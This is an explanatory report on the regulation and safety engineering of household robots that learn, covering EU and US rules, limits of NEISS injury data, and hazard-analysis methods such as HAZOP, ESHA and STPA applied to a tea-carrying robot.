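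Whether learned software needs an outside check depends on its job. A neural network that detects people and determines when the arm must stop performs a safety function and may need one. A network that only folds towels is outside this category if a separate conventional controller stops the arm. A notified body carries out the check and examines only the learned safety system, not the whole robot. It can examine a sample of the design, approve the maker's full quality system or verify each robot individually. If a supplier sells a learned person detector that a notified body has already approved, the robot maker does not need a second certificate merely for building it in.

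The rule leaves a gap for a robot that learns in the home. Its task policy can change every night without outside assessment, as long as a conventional system performs the safety functions. The maker alone judges whether that system is enough to keep the robot safe whatever the policy learns.

### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

Most machine-learning models in products stop learning before sale. For example, a manufacturer may train a person detector and then fix its parameters, so that it always gives the same output for the same image. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and specialists disagree about whether such a detector has it.

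Intertek (2025), a testing company, argued that the law applies to behaviour that came from learning, whenever the learning took place. This reading would cover nearly every neural network used for safety, including policies trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. Intertek referred to expert interpretations but named no expert, court or authority, and it sells the assessments that this reading would make compulsory.

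Its reading still has some support in the preamble, which justifies outside checks by citing opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. Opacity is also a problem in frozen networks, which are no easier to inspect than ones that keep learning. DGUV Forum (2025), a journal of Germany's statutory accident insurers, pointed out that classical methods cannot rigorously prove the safety of AI systems in machine protection. Such systems are deterministic, but tiny changes in conditions can make them appear unpredictable from outside.

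The narrower reading better fits the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" and the rule on risk assessment, which concerns behaviour that evolves after the maker places the machine on the market. Under the preamble, the third-party rules do not cover software that cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only for particular automated tasks. A frozen detector cannot learn or evolve, but it is doubtful whether it meets the second condition, because nobody programmed its responses in the usual sense. The insurers' testing organisation, DGUV Test, also distinguishes systems whose behaviour is fixed during development from those that keep learning in use, and it requires that continuous learning not dangerously affect safety functions.

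On balance, the narrow reading fits the text better, but not clearly enough for a maker to rely on it. Fleet learning is even harder to classify, because each robot's model is frozen between updates and the maker changes it, which makes "self-evolving" an odd description. In-home learning counts as self-evolving on either reading.

The Commission has not yet answered this question or the one about household appliances. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, it had issued four chapters of its new guide by 11 November 2026, on protection against corruption, seating, vibration and overhead power lines. The editorial group had not fully agreed its draft on AI safety functions. Even a finished chapter would not settle these questions, because the guide is "purely supportive and non-binding", according to draft minutes of the European Commission's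 *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). In a discussion of seat belts at that meeting, member states warned that courts would ultimately follow the legal text.

Until a court rules, the cautious course is to involve a notified body whenever a learned model performs a safety function. A maker can also avoid the issue by using conventional sensors and controllers for those functions.

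### Updates and substantial modification

The Machinery Regulation does not treat every update as a new product. A change made after sale, whether to hardware or software, is a "substantial modification" only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. The maker did not foresee or plan the change.
2. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. The machine now needs either guards or protective devices that require a change to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

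Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and must assess the machine again. Owners who modify their robots for their own use are exempt.

An update that the maker planned before sale is therefore never a substantial modification, however much it changes the robot. But the maker has to assess the update's risks before selling the robot, perhaps years before anyone has written the software. A plan to "add new skills" is too vague to assess, and it would be hard to argue that such a plan covers later updates.

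In-home learning fits the definition of substantial modification badly. If a robot teaches itself a dangerous new behaviour, the change is digital, unplanned and hazardous, but no person has carried it out. It is more natural to conclude that the maker sold a machine whose control system failed to keep it within its task space. Guidance may eventually help. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, from the European construction equipment industry body CECE, reported in April 2026 that work on substantial modification was under way.

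A maker that has reason to believe its robots do not comply must correct, withdraw or recall them immediately. If they also present a risk, it must immediately inform the national authorities. This applies to a robot that met every requirement in the laboratory but has since learned something unsafe.

### The rules for a robot that counts as an appliance

A home robot that the Machinery Regulation doesn't cover must still be safe. The Radio Equipment Directive requires protection of people, domestic animals and property, but it has no rule on learning and doesn't define a task space for the robot. The maker can do its own safety assessment.

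The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, covers consumer risks that more specific EU laws leave out. Makers must consider a product's evolving, learning and predictive functions when assessing those risks, if the nature of the product calls for it. The maker of a learning robot must therefore consider how the robot could change, but the regulation does not specify how to limit or record the changes. Makers must also report accidents that kill or seriously injure someone, whether the product is an appliance or machinery.

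The EU's AI Act may not fill this gap for every household robot. It imposes duties on "high-risk" AI, including risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale. An AI system built into a product is high-risk under these rules only if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component or the product itself, and product law must require a third party to assess that product.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, most of the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery as of July 2026. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from a French occupational-risk body, explains that machine makers should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on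 AI*, from the German commission that represents safety interests in standardisation, describes the change as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time.

Radio equipment stayed under the AI Act's own high-risk rules, which apply to AI in products from 2 August 2028. But under the Digital Omnibus, a product's AI does not become high-risk if the product needs a third-party check only for matters such as radio interference. A Wi-Fi robot that counts as a household appliance will therefore usually not have to meet those rules, even if a learned detector controls when its arm stops. The same detector in a robot that counts as machinery may need assessment by a notified body and, from 2028, may have to meet the new AI requirements, although the arm poses the same risk to a toddler in both cases.

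### Liability when a learning robot causes harm

The new Product Liability Directive covers products, including both appliances and machinery, placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury or damage to private property without proving that the maker was careless. They must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

A court judging whether a robot is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a maker who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The maker of a robot designed to explore would therefore have a poor defence in arguing that nobody told the robot to do what it did.

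A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software or an update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A maker that can send updates counts as having control, so this will apply to nearly every connected robot. The maker of a robot that learns in the home therefore has a financial reason to monitor what its robots learn, even where no safety law explicitly requires monitoring.

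Courts can also order a maker to disclose relevant evidence, which may include records that the Machinery Regulation reserves for the authorities. They must presume a defect if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A robot that injured someone outside its defined task space could trigger this presumption, but only if it legally counts as machinery.

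### The United States

The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) generally does not approve products before sale. Products covered by a mandatory safety rule need a certificate, and children's products need independent testing, but no mandatory safety rule is specific to home robots. A maker may still seek UL 3300 certification because shops and insurers want it.

A company's main duty is to report a danger once it learns of one. Makers, importers, distributors and retailers must report to the CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. This applies even if no one has been hurt. If they are unsure whether the information is reportable, they can normally take up to ten working days to investigate.

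The CPSC can order a company to stop selling a product, warn the public, and repair the product, replace it or refund buyers. It must first hold a hearing, so it negotiates most recalls instead. The agency also collects injury data, but these show a danger only after people have been hurt.

Fleet learning fits this system fairly well, because one faulty update puts the same defect into thousands of robots and the maker can often remove it with another update. In-home learning fits less well, because one robot may learn to swing its arm too fast while the others never do, and the maker might treat the case as a one-off. But all the robots have the learning method that allowed it, so the maker would be wise to treat that method as the possible defect.

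### An update that adds stove use

Suppose a company sells a household robot in Germany and the United States in 2027. The robot tidies rooms, does laundry and unloads dishwashers. In 2028 the company wants to send out an update that lets the robot turn on the stove and stir a pan. With the update, the robot could start a fire, spill hot oil or leave a pan handle within a child's reach.

In Germany, the company must first determine whether the robot counts as machinery. The update does not settle this, because cooking is a household task like laundry. If the robot is machinery, the company must check its original risk assessment. If it had planned for cooking in 2027, assessed the fire and burn risks and fitted suitable protection, the update would not be a substantial modification. The company would log any new safety software and could release the update once tests confirmed its earlier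 assumptions.

If an update lets the robot cook and the company did not plan for cooking, the update creates new hazards and takes the robot beyond its defined task space. If the robot then needs a heat sensor that can shut off the stove, and the sensor has to connect to the safety controller, the update is a substantial modification and the company must assess the robot again as if it were new. Leaving out the sensor would not avoid this, because the definition of a substantial modification depends on what protection the risk requires. If the sensor relies on a learned model to recognise burning oil, a notified body may have to examine the sensor too.

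If the existing protection is enough and the company changes only the cooking policy, the update creates a new hazard but does not meet the third condition for a substantial modification. The company should still redo its risk assessment, because the old one described a robot that never touched the stove. Any robot it sells afterwards with cooking installed needs a full assessment that covers cooking.

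If the robot is an appliance, there is no task space to redefine, and the maker decides whether the robot remains safe. However, the Commission's Blue Guide, its general guide to EU product rules, advises treating a product as new if a change alters its original performance, purpose or type. Adding stove use to a laundry robot would probably count as such a change. If a fire followed, the maker could not defend itself by showing that the robot was safe when sold, because its own update introduced the fault.

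In the United States, the company could release the update without asking the CPSC. Suppose the company then finds in its logs that robots in three homes walked away from pans of hot oil. Nobody has been hurt, but the company probably has enough information to trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline. It should disable cooking on every robot at once, but it would still have to report the defect even if the fix reached all of them overnight.

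## What household injury records show

Under ISO 12100, a designer has to list hazards before estimating their risks, and household injury records are an easy place to start. The largest collection in the United States is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which the CPSC has run since 1972. NEISS contains very little about robots, so the designer mostly has to reason from injuries involving floors, furniture and appliances. These data help the designer decide which hazards to list, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely each hazard is.

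### How NEISS produces an estimate

NEISS relies on a sample of hospital emergency departments. In *Modernization or Misstep* (2026), Courtney Griffin of the Consumer Federation of America describes how a coordinator at each hospital reads the day's records and selects the cases that meet the system's criteria. The coordinator then gives each product a code, enters details such as the patient's age, and writes a short account of the accident.

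Each case has a statistical weight, roughly the number of similar cases it represents nationwide. According to CPSC's *NEISS Coding Manual* (2020), one case can represent up to 50. In 2024 the sample contained 73,462 injuries involving stairs, ramps, landings or floors, from which the CPSC estimated a national total of 3,101,789, an average weight of about 42. The agency puts the standard error at 12%, so the true total could plausibly be from 2.4 to 3.8 million.

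That range accounts only for sampling error. The CPSC selected 100 hospitals for 2024, but only 77 reported. If the missing hospitals treat different kinds of patients from those that reported, the estimates could be wrong by an amount the standard error does not measure.

The weights also make rare hazards hard to detect. Suppose household robots sent 40 people to emergency departments in a year. With an average weight of 42, the sample would be expected to contain about one of those cases, and would have a nearly 40% chance of containing none.

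A coordinator can code up to three products for one injury. If a child falls off a sofa, hits a table and lands on the floor, the injury counts in three product groups, so adding the groups together overstates the number of injured children. CPSC's *NEISS Product Code Comparability Table* (2023) records that coders stopped entering a third product in 2000 and resumed in 2019. This change could make some products look more dangerous after 2019 than before.

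A product code does not establish cause either. In *Consumer Product-Related Injuries and Deaths in the United States*, Schroeder (2026) warns against concluding that the products caused the injuries. A toddler who trips over a toy and one who loses balance may both appear under "floors". Schroeder also estimates that emergency departments treated only 15.1 million of the 38.8 million product-related injuries that received medical attention in 2024. NEISS has no record of a burn that a parent treats at the kitchen tap, a near miss or an injured dog.

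### Injuries to children under five

The table gives the CPSC's 2024 estimates for children under five. The last column, which is not from NEISS, shows how a designer might derive a possible robot hazard from each product group by asking how the robot could cause a similar accident.

| Product group | Estimated injuries | Per 100,000 children | What a robot could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, ramps, landings, floors | 325,720 | 1,767 | Leave a toy on a stair or water on the floor |
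| Beds, mattresses, pillows | 200,919 | 1,090 | Remove a bed rail to change the sheets and not replace it |
| Chairs, sofas | 151,754 | 823 | Leave a chair where a child can climb from it to a window |
| Tables | 92,981 | 504 | Move a table into the path a toddler usually runs along |
| Drug poisonings | 48,099 | 261 | Tidy a pill bottle onto a low shelf |
| Doors and panels other than glass | 39,557 | 215 | Close a door on fingers, or open one that leads to the stairs |
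| Desks, cabinets, shelves, racks | 38,542 | 209 | Leave drawers open |
| Ovens and ranges | 9,062 | 49 | Leave a pan handle within reach |
| Washers and dryers | 675 | 4 | Leave the door open after unloading |

The common causes of injury change with a child's age. In the CPSC's finer breakdown, babies under one had bed-related injuries at a rate of 2,140 per 100,000, compared with 830 for children aged one to four, but about 95% of the injuries involving doors were to the older group. When a baby learns to walk, the precautions a household robot needs to take can therefore change within a few months, even if the robot's policy does not.

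People aged 65 and over also had an estimated 1.4 million injuries involving stairs and floors, and another 124,149 involving carpets and rugs. Schroeder attributes more than 70% of the 59,900 product-related deaths in 2023 to falls, with older people making up the largest share. A robot that parks in a dark hallway or leaves the corner of a rug folded over could cause such a fall even if it is not moving when the person arrives.

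### Is indirect harm the larger danger?

Floors and furniture rank highest in the table, while washers and dryers rank lowest despite their powerful motors. One could infer that a household robot may do more harm by moving furniture, opening doors or leaving objects about than by touching a child. A tidying robot does these things all day. If it leaves a chair under a window and a child climbs onto it an hour later, a contact sensor on the robot's arm will not prevent a fall.

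About 17% of the drug poisonings ended in hospital admission or death before arrival, compared with 6% of injuries involving nursery equipment. Most cases in both groups involved children under five. Even a robot that moves gently could therefore cause serious harm by putting pills in the wrong place.

NEISS does not record exposure, meaning how much time people spend near a product or how often they use it. Its rates are injuries per 100,000 people, regardless of exposure. If a toddler spent ten hours a day on floors and stairs and ten minutes a week within reach of a washer or dryer, the 2024 rates would give about 4.8 injuries per million hours for floors and stairs and 4.3 for washers and dryers. These exposure times are invented, but they show that the two hourly rates could be similar even though floors and stairs are involved in nearly 500 times as many injuries.

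Washers are also a poor stand-in for robot arms. A washing machine keeps its moving parts behind a door that locks during the cycle, which may be the main reason for its low injury count, while a robot's arm has to move in the open. Hardly any homes had a humanoid in 2024, so the data could not have shown many injuries from contact with one, however dangerous such contact might be.

A robot could also prevent some of these injuries. If it picks up more toys than it drops, the household may have fewer falls than before it arrived. To find out, an assessor would need to compare similar homes with and without the robot, and NEISS does not provide that comparison.

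The injury data justify including indirect harm in the hazard analysis, but not ranking it above contact. To estimate probabilities, the maker needs its own records of how many hours the robot works near children, how many doors it opens and how often it leaves something in the wrong place.

### Vacuum brushes and falling furniture

Some household injuries are more like those a robot might cause than the broad product groups suggest. Burn surgeons have described toddlers who put a hand into the rotating brush of an upright vacuum cleaner. The brush keeps turning against the trapped skin, and the friction can cause a burn deep enough to need a skin graft. A robot vacuum usually has a much weaker motor, but the same injury could happen with any roller or belt that a child can reach. A designer who limits only how hard a part presses could miss this hazard, because the damage also depends on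 how fast the surface moves and for how long.

Robots with arms could cause furniture to tip over. A chest of drawers becomes less stable when several drawers are open, and it may fall forward if a child climbs on them. A robot that puts away laundry may leave the drawers open. It may also lean on one. The mandatory US stability tests for clothing storage furniture simulate children weighing up to 60 pounds (27 kg), and a 61 kg humanoid such as Figure 03 could put far more weight on a drawer than that. NEISS's broad furniture groups do not separate a child hit by a falling chest from one who ran into it, so a designer has to read the written accounts to count tip-overs.

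### Lawn mowers and bystanders

Lawn mowers offer the best-documented comparison with household robots. *Children treated for lawn mower-related injuries in US emergency departments, 1990-2014* (2017) used NEISS data on people under 18. The researchers read every case account to correct coding errors and work out how each injury happened. They estimated 212,258 injuries over the 25 years, about 8,500 a year, and found that the annual rate fell by 60%. They thought safer designs and public education had probably contributed to the fall.

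Among children under five, hot surfaces were the most common cause of mower injuries, accounting for 40% of injuries with a known mechanism, while cuts accounted for only 9%. Objects thrown by the mower were involved in half of the injuries to bystanders of all ages. Bystanders and passengers were nearly four times as likely as operators to need hospital admission, although the records identified the person's role in fewer than half of the cases.

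A designer who considered only the blade would therefore have missed much of the harm to young children. The industry's 2012 test procedure for shielding hot surfaces had a similar gap, because the probe was positioned as a large adult man in the driver's seat would hold it, whereas a toddler can approach the engine from the side. Testers could easily make the same mistake with a household robot if they checked its hot motors or pinch points only from where an adult normally stands.

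These results do not transfer directly to robotic mowers, because battery-powered mowers have no hot petrol engine and many robotic models have small, light blades. In 2024 the CPSC estimated 748 mower injuries to children under five. The researchers treated any NEISS estimate below 1,200 as potentially unstable, and both this figure and the 675 injuries from washers and dryers fall below that threshold.

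### Cleaning products

Cleaning products left within reach can injure young children. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Household cleaning products remain a major pediatric injury risk* (2026) describes a study, also based on NEISS, that estimated about 240,800 emergency visits by children aged five and under from 2007 to 2022, or about 15,000 a year. Bleach was involved in 30% of cases and detergents in 29%, and 64% of the diagnoses were poisoning. Children aged one and two were at greatest risk.

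Detergent packets went on sale in 2012. Injuries from them rose quickly until 2015 and then declined, possibly because makers introduced child-resistant, opaque containers and bitter-tasting films. Injuries from spray bottles did not change significantly. The contrast suggests that packaging can protect children even when adults are careless, but a child-resistant lid works only when it is closed. A robot that does the laundry would have to close the lid fully and check that it is closed.

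Limits on force do not reduce this hazard, so it is easier to keep the bleach away from the robot, for example in a cupboard the robot cannot unlock.

### Robotic mowers and hedgehogs

NEISS covers only people, so designers who want to protect animals need other evidence. Some of the best comes from tests of robotic mower collisions with hedgehogs, which are active at night, when owners often run the mowers.

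Rasmussen and colleagues tested 18 models of robotic mower on dead hedgehogs (*Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, 2021). Every model had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and none detected young ones weighing less than 200 grams. Some models caused severe damage, while others consistently caused none. Mowers with pivoting blades, skid plates or front-wheel drive caused less damage.

A 2024 follow-up by Rasmussen's group tested 19 mower models and again found that only some were harmful. Larger hedgehogs were less likely to be injured, and height mattered most. This time, the technical features the researchers examined did not affect the probability of injury. Buyers therefore cannot identify a safe mower from its feature list, and the researchers proposed a standard collision test instead.

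Unlike injury records, these experiments tested each mower against a hedgehog under known conditions. But the hedgehogs were dead, so they could not run away or curl up, and a kitten or a crawling baby would behave differently from a live hedgehog too. The result for small hedgehogs still applies indoors, where a bump sensor that reliably detects an adult's leg may not respond to a very light animal.

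An owner can also avoid most encounters by running the mower only in daylight, provided that software updates cannot change the schedule.

### Injuries from robots themselves

An analyst cannot find household robot injuries in NEISS by looking up a single code. Under the 2020 coding manual, coders group toy robots with dolls, plush toys and action figures, and do not report injuries from industrial robots. All other robots, which would include a household humanoid, share code 0557 with computers, electronic games and USB cables.

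Robot vacuums may be even harder to find. The manual has no separate code for them, so a coder could reasonably choose either the vacuum cleaner code, 0115, or the one for computers. The CPSC can add codes when it wants to track a new product, as it did for hoverboards and powered skateboards in 2020. Its summary of later changes, up to January 2023, lists no code for robots.

The remaining option is to search the written accounts for words such as "robot" or for brand names. The results depend on what the patient said and what the hospital staff wrote down. The search would miss a fall over a robot vacuum if it was recorded only as "tripped over vacuum".

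News reports fill some of the gap, though journalists favour strange events over common ones. *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (Crowe, 2015) describes a 52-year-old woman in South Korea who was napping on the floor when a robot vacuum caught her hair. It ran for more than a minute, and firefighters had to free her. She lost only a few strands of hair. The article originally called the machine a Roomba, but Roomba's maker, iRobot, said the vacuum was not one of its models.

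The robot was picking up hair from the floor, as it did every day, when it caught the hair of someone sleeping there. It did not need to learn anything to cause this accident. Sleeping on the floor is common in South Korea, so a hazard analysis for that market should have included it.

In the second case, a humanoid robot accidentally kicked a child in the chest. Ulanoff (2026) discussed a video of the incident in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, published by TechRadar in June. TechRadar tagged the robot as a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. Ulanoff argued for keeping robots away from people until they are completely safe, a standard that no household appliance meets.

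Video alone cannot show why a robot kicked. The cause could be a learned balance controller that took a quick step, a programmed routine that did not respond to the child, or a person operating the robot by remote control. Each cause would need a different remedy, and an investigator would need the robot's logs to tell them apart. Two incidents are also not enough to estimate how often such accidents happen, because nobody has published how many hours these robots spend near people.

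### What NEISS-R will and will not fix

The CPSC is replacing its manual system just as the first humanoids reach homes. CPSC (2026) announced the new system, NEISS-R, on 22 July and expects it to be fully in effect by the start of 2027. According to Burr & Forman's *CPSC's NEISS Overhaul*, an article from a US law firm, the agency wants to expand from about 70 hospitals in 36 states to 100 hospitals in all 50 states. A contractor, Konza Health, will extract the data automatically from electronic health records.

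Faster reporting would help the CPSC notice a faulty fleet update sooner. Automation may also reduce mistakes. Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026) reports that the current system produces tens of thousands of erroneous data points a year.

Detection of rare injuries will improve less than the increase in records suggests. Burr & Forman expect the number of records to rise from about 400,000 a year to 2 million, but many of the new ones may have nothing to do with consumer products. KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* reports that the planned list of more than 10,000 conditions includes contact with stingrays. The number of hospitals matters more for detecting robot injuries. If the new hospitals are similar in size to the old ones, going from 77 to 100 would reduce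 the chance of missing all 40 robot injuries in the earlier example from nearly 40% to about 30%.

Identifying the product involved in an injury may become harder. Coordinators now work with emergency staff to make sure that records describe what was involved. KFF Health News reports that without these coordinators, staff may no longer learn which details the CPSC needs. An automated system can find a broken wrist from its diagnosis code, but it cannot identify a robot's involvement if no one recorded it.

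Hospital participation is also uncertain. Mass General Brigham, a large Boston hospital group, has declined to join because of concerns about patient privacy, and several other groups had not signed up when KFF Health News contacted them. Lawyers question whether the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can require hospitals to take part. Route Fifty reported that the administration had softened its demand by August. If the hospitals that refuse differ from those that join, the new sample will have the same weakness as the old one.

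The change will also make trends harder to interpret. When the CPSC introduced a new sample of hospitals in 2024, it collected data from both the old and new samples for a year, and Schroeder used the overlap to adjust the earlier estimates. The announcement of NEISS-R mentions no such overlap. If injuries coded under computers rise in 2027, analysts may struggle to tell whether robots are hurting more people or the new system is simply picking up more cases.

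The announcement does not mention a code for household robots or a field for software versions either. If a robot's policy changes after sale, the model name alone cannot identify which policy it was running. The CPSC can follow up a case by interviewing the people involved, but Burr & Forman report that it does so in fewer than 1% of cases. For now, only the maker is likely to have the evidence to connect an injury to a particular policy, and only if it recorded which policy was running at the time.

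## Choosing a hazard-analysis method

Injury records contain almost nothing about robots that carry tea or open drawers. To find the hazards of such robots before an accident, a designer needs hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers developed most of the established methods for chemical plants, aircraft and other systems whose behaviour they had specified in advance. Four tests help to show which methods still work for a robot that learns:

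1. Does the method need a fixed design?
2. Does it need a complete list of the robot's tasks?
3. Can it find harm when nothing has failed?
4. Can the maker repeat it cheaply after each change to the policy?

The fourth test is harder for in-home learning than for fleet learning, because the analysis has to hold in advance for every policy the robot's fixed limits allow.

We can compare the methods using the example of a robot that carries a mug of hot tea to someone in an armchair. A learned policy chooses the robot's path, speed and grip.

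### Failure modes and fault trees

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists each part of a machine, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure, then rates how serious the effect is. For example, if the force sensor in the tea robot's hand reads too low, the hand squeezes too hard and the mug may break. If it reads too high, the hand loosens and the mug falls. Engineers usually apply FMEA late, once they have a detailed design, according to *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014), a study from Bristol Robotics Laboratory.

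FMEA suits motors, sensors and brakes, which stay the same when the policy changes. It does not suit the policy itself, because a robot can hand hot tea to a toddler while every part works. After a policy change, the analyst can keep the list of hardware failures but has to recheck their effects. A finger that suddenly goes limp does little harm if the robot always puts the mug on a table, but the spilled tea could scald someone if the robot has learned to pass the mug over their lap.

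In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with one accident and works back through its causes, joining them with AND if all of them must happen and with OR if any one is enough. Boolean algebra then gives the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that cause the accident. If the events in a cut set are independent, the probability that they all happen is the product of their individual probabilities.

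Suppose the tea robot crushes a mug only if both the policy commands too much force and a separate force limiter isn't working. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the policy commands too much force in one hour out of 10 and the limiter isn't working in one hour out of 100,000. The probability of a crushed mug in any hour is then 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million. If an update makes the policy command too much force every hour, that probability rises tenfold, even though the limiter hasn't changed.

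The analyst can avoid this problem by giving the learned event a probability of 1 from the start. The result, one in 100,000 per hour, holds for every future policy, as long as the policy cannot disable the limiter. If a cut set contains only learned behaviour, such as putting the tea within a toddler's reach, its probability becomes 1, so the designer can see that no fixed limit prevents the accident.

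A fault tree contains only the causes that someone thought of. Dogramadzi and colleagues used FMEA and fault trees on a search-and-rescue robot and had trouble finding failure rates for software and human error. They also thought it would be hard to predict all the basic events for a fully autonomous robot.

### HAZOP and a robot waiter

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts from what the designers intended. A team applies guidewords to each important quantity, such as speed or force: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, early, late, before and after. For the tea robot, "more" speed could spill the tea, and "late" release could leave a person pulling on a mug the robot still holds.

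None of these deviations requires a broken part, so HAZOP can catch some harmful choices by a learned policy. It is weaker when the robot does what its designers intended, such as delivering tea to someone who has fallen asleep. It also needs a description of each task, so it does not cover tasks the robot discovers for itself.

The evidence on HAZOP from earlier robots is mixed. *Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield et al., 2012) describes one study in which a modified HAZOP was better than fault trees at finding hazards involving users. It also cites an objection that HAZOP usually begins with a block diagram of the system, which helps a team find failing components but not hazards that arise from doing a task.

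Dogramadzi and colleagues in Bristol ran into a similar problem when they analysed the design of a robot waiter that would take orders and deliver drinks. In six sessions between April and June 2011, they used SHARD, a version of HAZOP for software. Its six guidewords cover a service that the robot fails to provide, provides when it shouldn't, provides too early or too late, or provides with obviously or subtly wrong values.

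The guideword sessions identified useful hazards for the robot waiter. Its arm might hit the table or smash into the closed door of the drinks compartment, and a cup might slip or spin in the gripper. But the team kept drifting from the guidewords to discussing what the robot might encounter. A robot that crosses a room too fast could hit a chair or a child, and nothing in the guidewords led the team to consider which. The analysis covered only the outside objects already involved in the waiter's job.

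The specification excluded some hazards before the analysis began, because the team assumed plastic bottles or lidded cups, a floor without stairs, and no need to handle hot drinks differently from cold ones. These simplifications were reasonable for a design exercise, but an analysis of a real home that relied on them would miss scalds and falls downstairs. An assessor should therefore read the assumptions before the list of hazards.

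HAZOP is also slow. The Bristol team applied this kind of analysis to only part of their design because it took so long. If a household robot had 200 subtasks and a team spent five minutes on each of SHARD's six guidewords for every subtask, the analysis would take 100 hours of meetings. A maker could manage that once, but not every week. Reviewing only the tasks that an update was meant to improve would save time, but it is risky because retraining a neural network can also change how it performs other tasks.

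### Surveying the home

The Bristol team concluded that a robot needs many abilities that nobody lists as part of its job. They divided its work into mission tasks, such as delivering drinks, and non-mission tasks, such as getting past a dog without tripping anyone. They suspected that non-mission tasks might make up the great majority of an autonomous robot's work.

Environmental survey hazard analysis (ESHA) starts from the robot's surroundings. Analysts go through everything the robot could meet, category by category. For each item, they record how the robot should interact with it, how the interaction could go wrong, what harm might follow and how to prevent it. The table gives examples from an ESHA study of a guide robot for a care home, with questions a designer could ask about the tea robot.

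| Category | Examples from the care home | Question for the tea robot |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Polished tiles, full-height mirrors | Could it mistake a reflection for a doorway? |
| Point-like objects | Lamps, cookers | Could a bright lamp blind its camera? |
| Line-like objects | Cables, doorsteps, stair edges | Will the tea spill when it crosses a cable? |
| Surfaces | Spilt beads, water, thick carpet | Could it slip while holding the mug? |
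| Solid objects | Walking sticks, wheelchairs, balls | What if a rolling ball hits it? |
| Agents | Guide dogs, other robots, children playing with the robot | What if a child grabs the mug? |

The team first tried ESHA with outsiders at a workshop in September 2011, where four people spent less than two hours on the robot waiter. They noted that the robot could slip on spilt liquid or broken glass, and that a doorstep could tip it onto someone. A fall could also damage a sensor and cause a later accident. The earlier SHARD sessions had identified ways the robot could spill a drink, and the ESHA survey added the effects of a spill on the robot itself.

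The care-home study followed in 2012 and considered a robot whose sensors might miss a staircase or mistake it for a wall. The robot could then fall and hit the person it was guiding. The proposed protections included a baby gate and a sensor pointed at the floor. A master's student did most of the work and listed the objects by brainstorming rather than surveying a care home. A third trial, on the search-and-rescue robot, went less well because nobody involved knew enough about rescue work. That should be less of a problem for household robots, since most people know what homes contain.

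These trials suggest that ESHA prompts different questions from SHARD, but not that it finds more hazards. Nobody gave two separate teams the same robot and the same amount of time and counted the hazards each found. The workshop group also needed help from the method's inventors to complete the form. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021) reported generally positive reactions to later trials, but most participants were academic researchers and students, not safety specialists.

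ESHA does well on the first three tests. It requires only a general idea of what the robot will do, and it can identify harm that occurs without a failure. Most of the survey remains valid after a policy change, because the stairs and the dog are still there. The analysts do have to reconsider the interactions when the robot gains an ability, such as opening a door that was previously just an obstacle.

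The main difficulty is that the number of possible encounters grows rapidly as a robot takes on more tasks in more places, until listing them by hand takes too much work. Dogramadzi and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that future robots should identify unfamiliar objects and develop suitable safety functions themselves. This would help in thousands of different homes, but a learned component would then be performing a safety function, and it is hard to achieve a performance level with such components.

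### STPA and unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), treats accidents as failures of control. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) contrasts its focus on unsafe interactions between parts with the fault tree's focus on parts that fail. The method has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the tea robot, a scald is a loss, and an unsecured mug of hot tea above a person is a hazard.
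2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back. The policy commands the arm and hand, and cameras and force sensors report the result.
3. Look for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would create a hazard in some situation.
4. Find loss scenarios, which explain why the robot might act that way.

In the third step, the analyst checks each command against four kinds of error. For the command to release the mug, the results might look like this:

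| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| The robot doesn't give the command when it should | It holds on while the person pulls |
| It gives the command when it shouldn't | It opens its hand above someone asleep |
| It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order | It lets go before the person has hold of the mug |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | It opens its fingers halfway, and the handle catches |

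In one possible loss scenario for the third row, the robot misidentifies a cushion as a person's hand. An FMEA would probably miss this because the camera and motors both work. The analyst can turn this scenario into a requirement, such as keeping the robot's hand closed until its force sensors show that someone is supporting the mug.

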